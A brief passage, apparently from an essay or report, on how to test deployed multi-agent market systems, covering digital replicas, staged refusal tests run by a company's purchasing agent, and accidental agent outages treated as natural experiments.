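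Deployed systems are harder to test because nobody can copy a market and rerun it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* notes that researchers normally fork a physical system only after building a digital representation of it. The test result then depends on how well that representation captures other companies' agents, whose instructions and memories may be secret. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, which would suit a refusal test. A company could have its purchasing agent decline a supplier's demand on a few small orders and track any changes in its prices and access.

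Agents are sometimes removed by accident. If a large trading agent goes offline for a day, the other agents' prices and profits during the outage are evidence about its influence, provided someone was already recording them.
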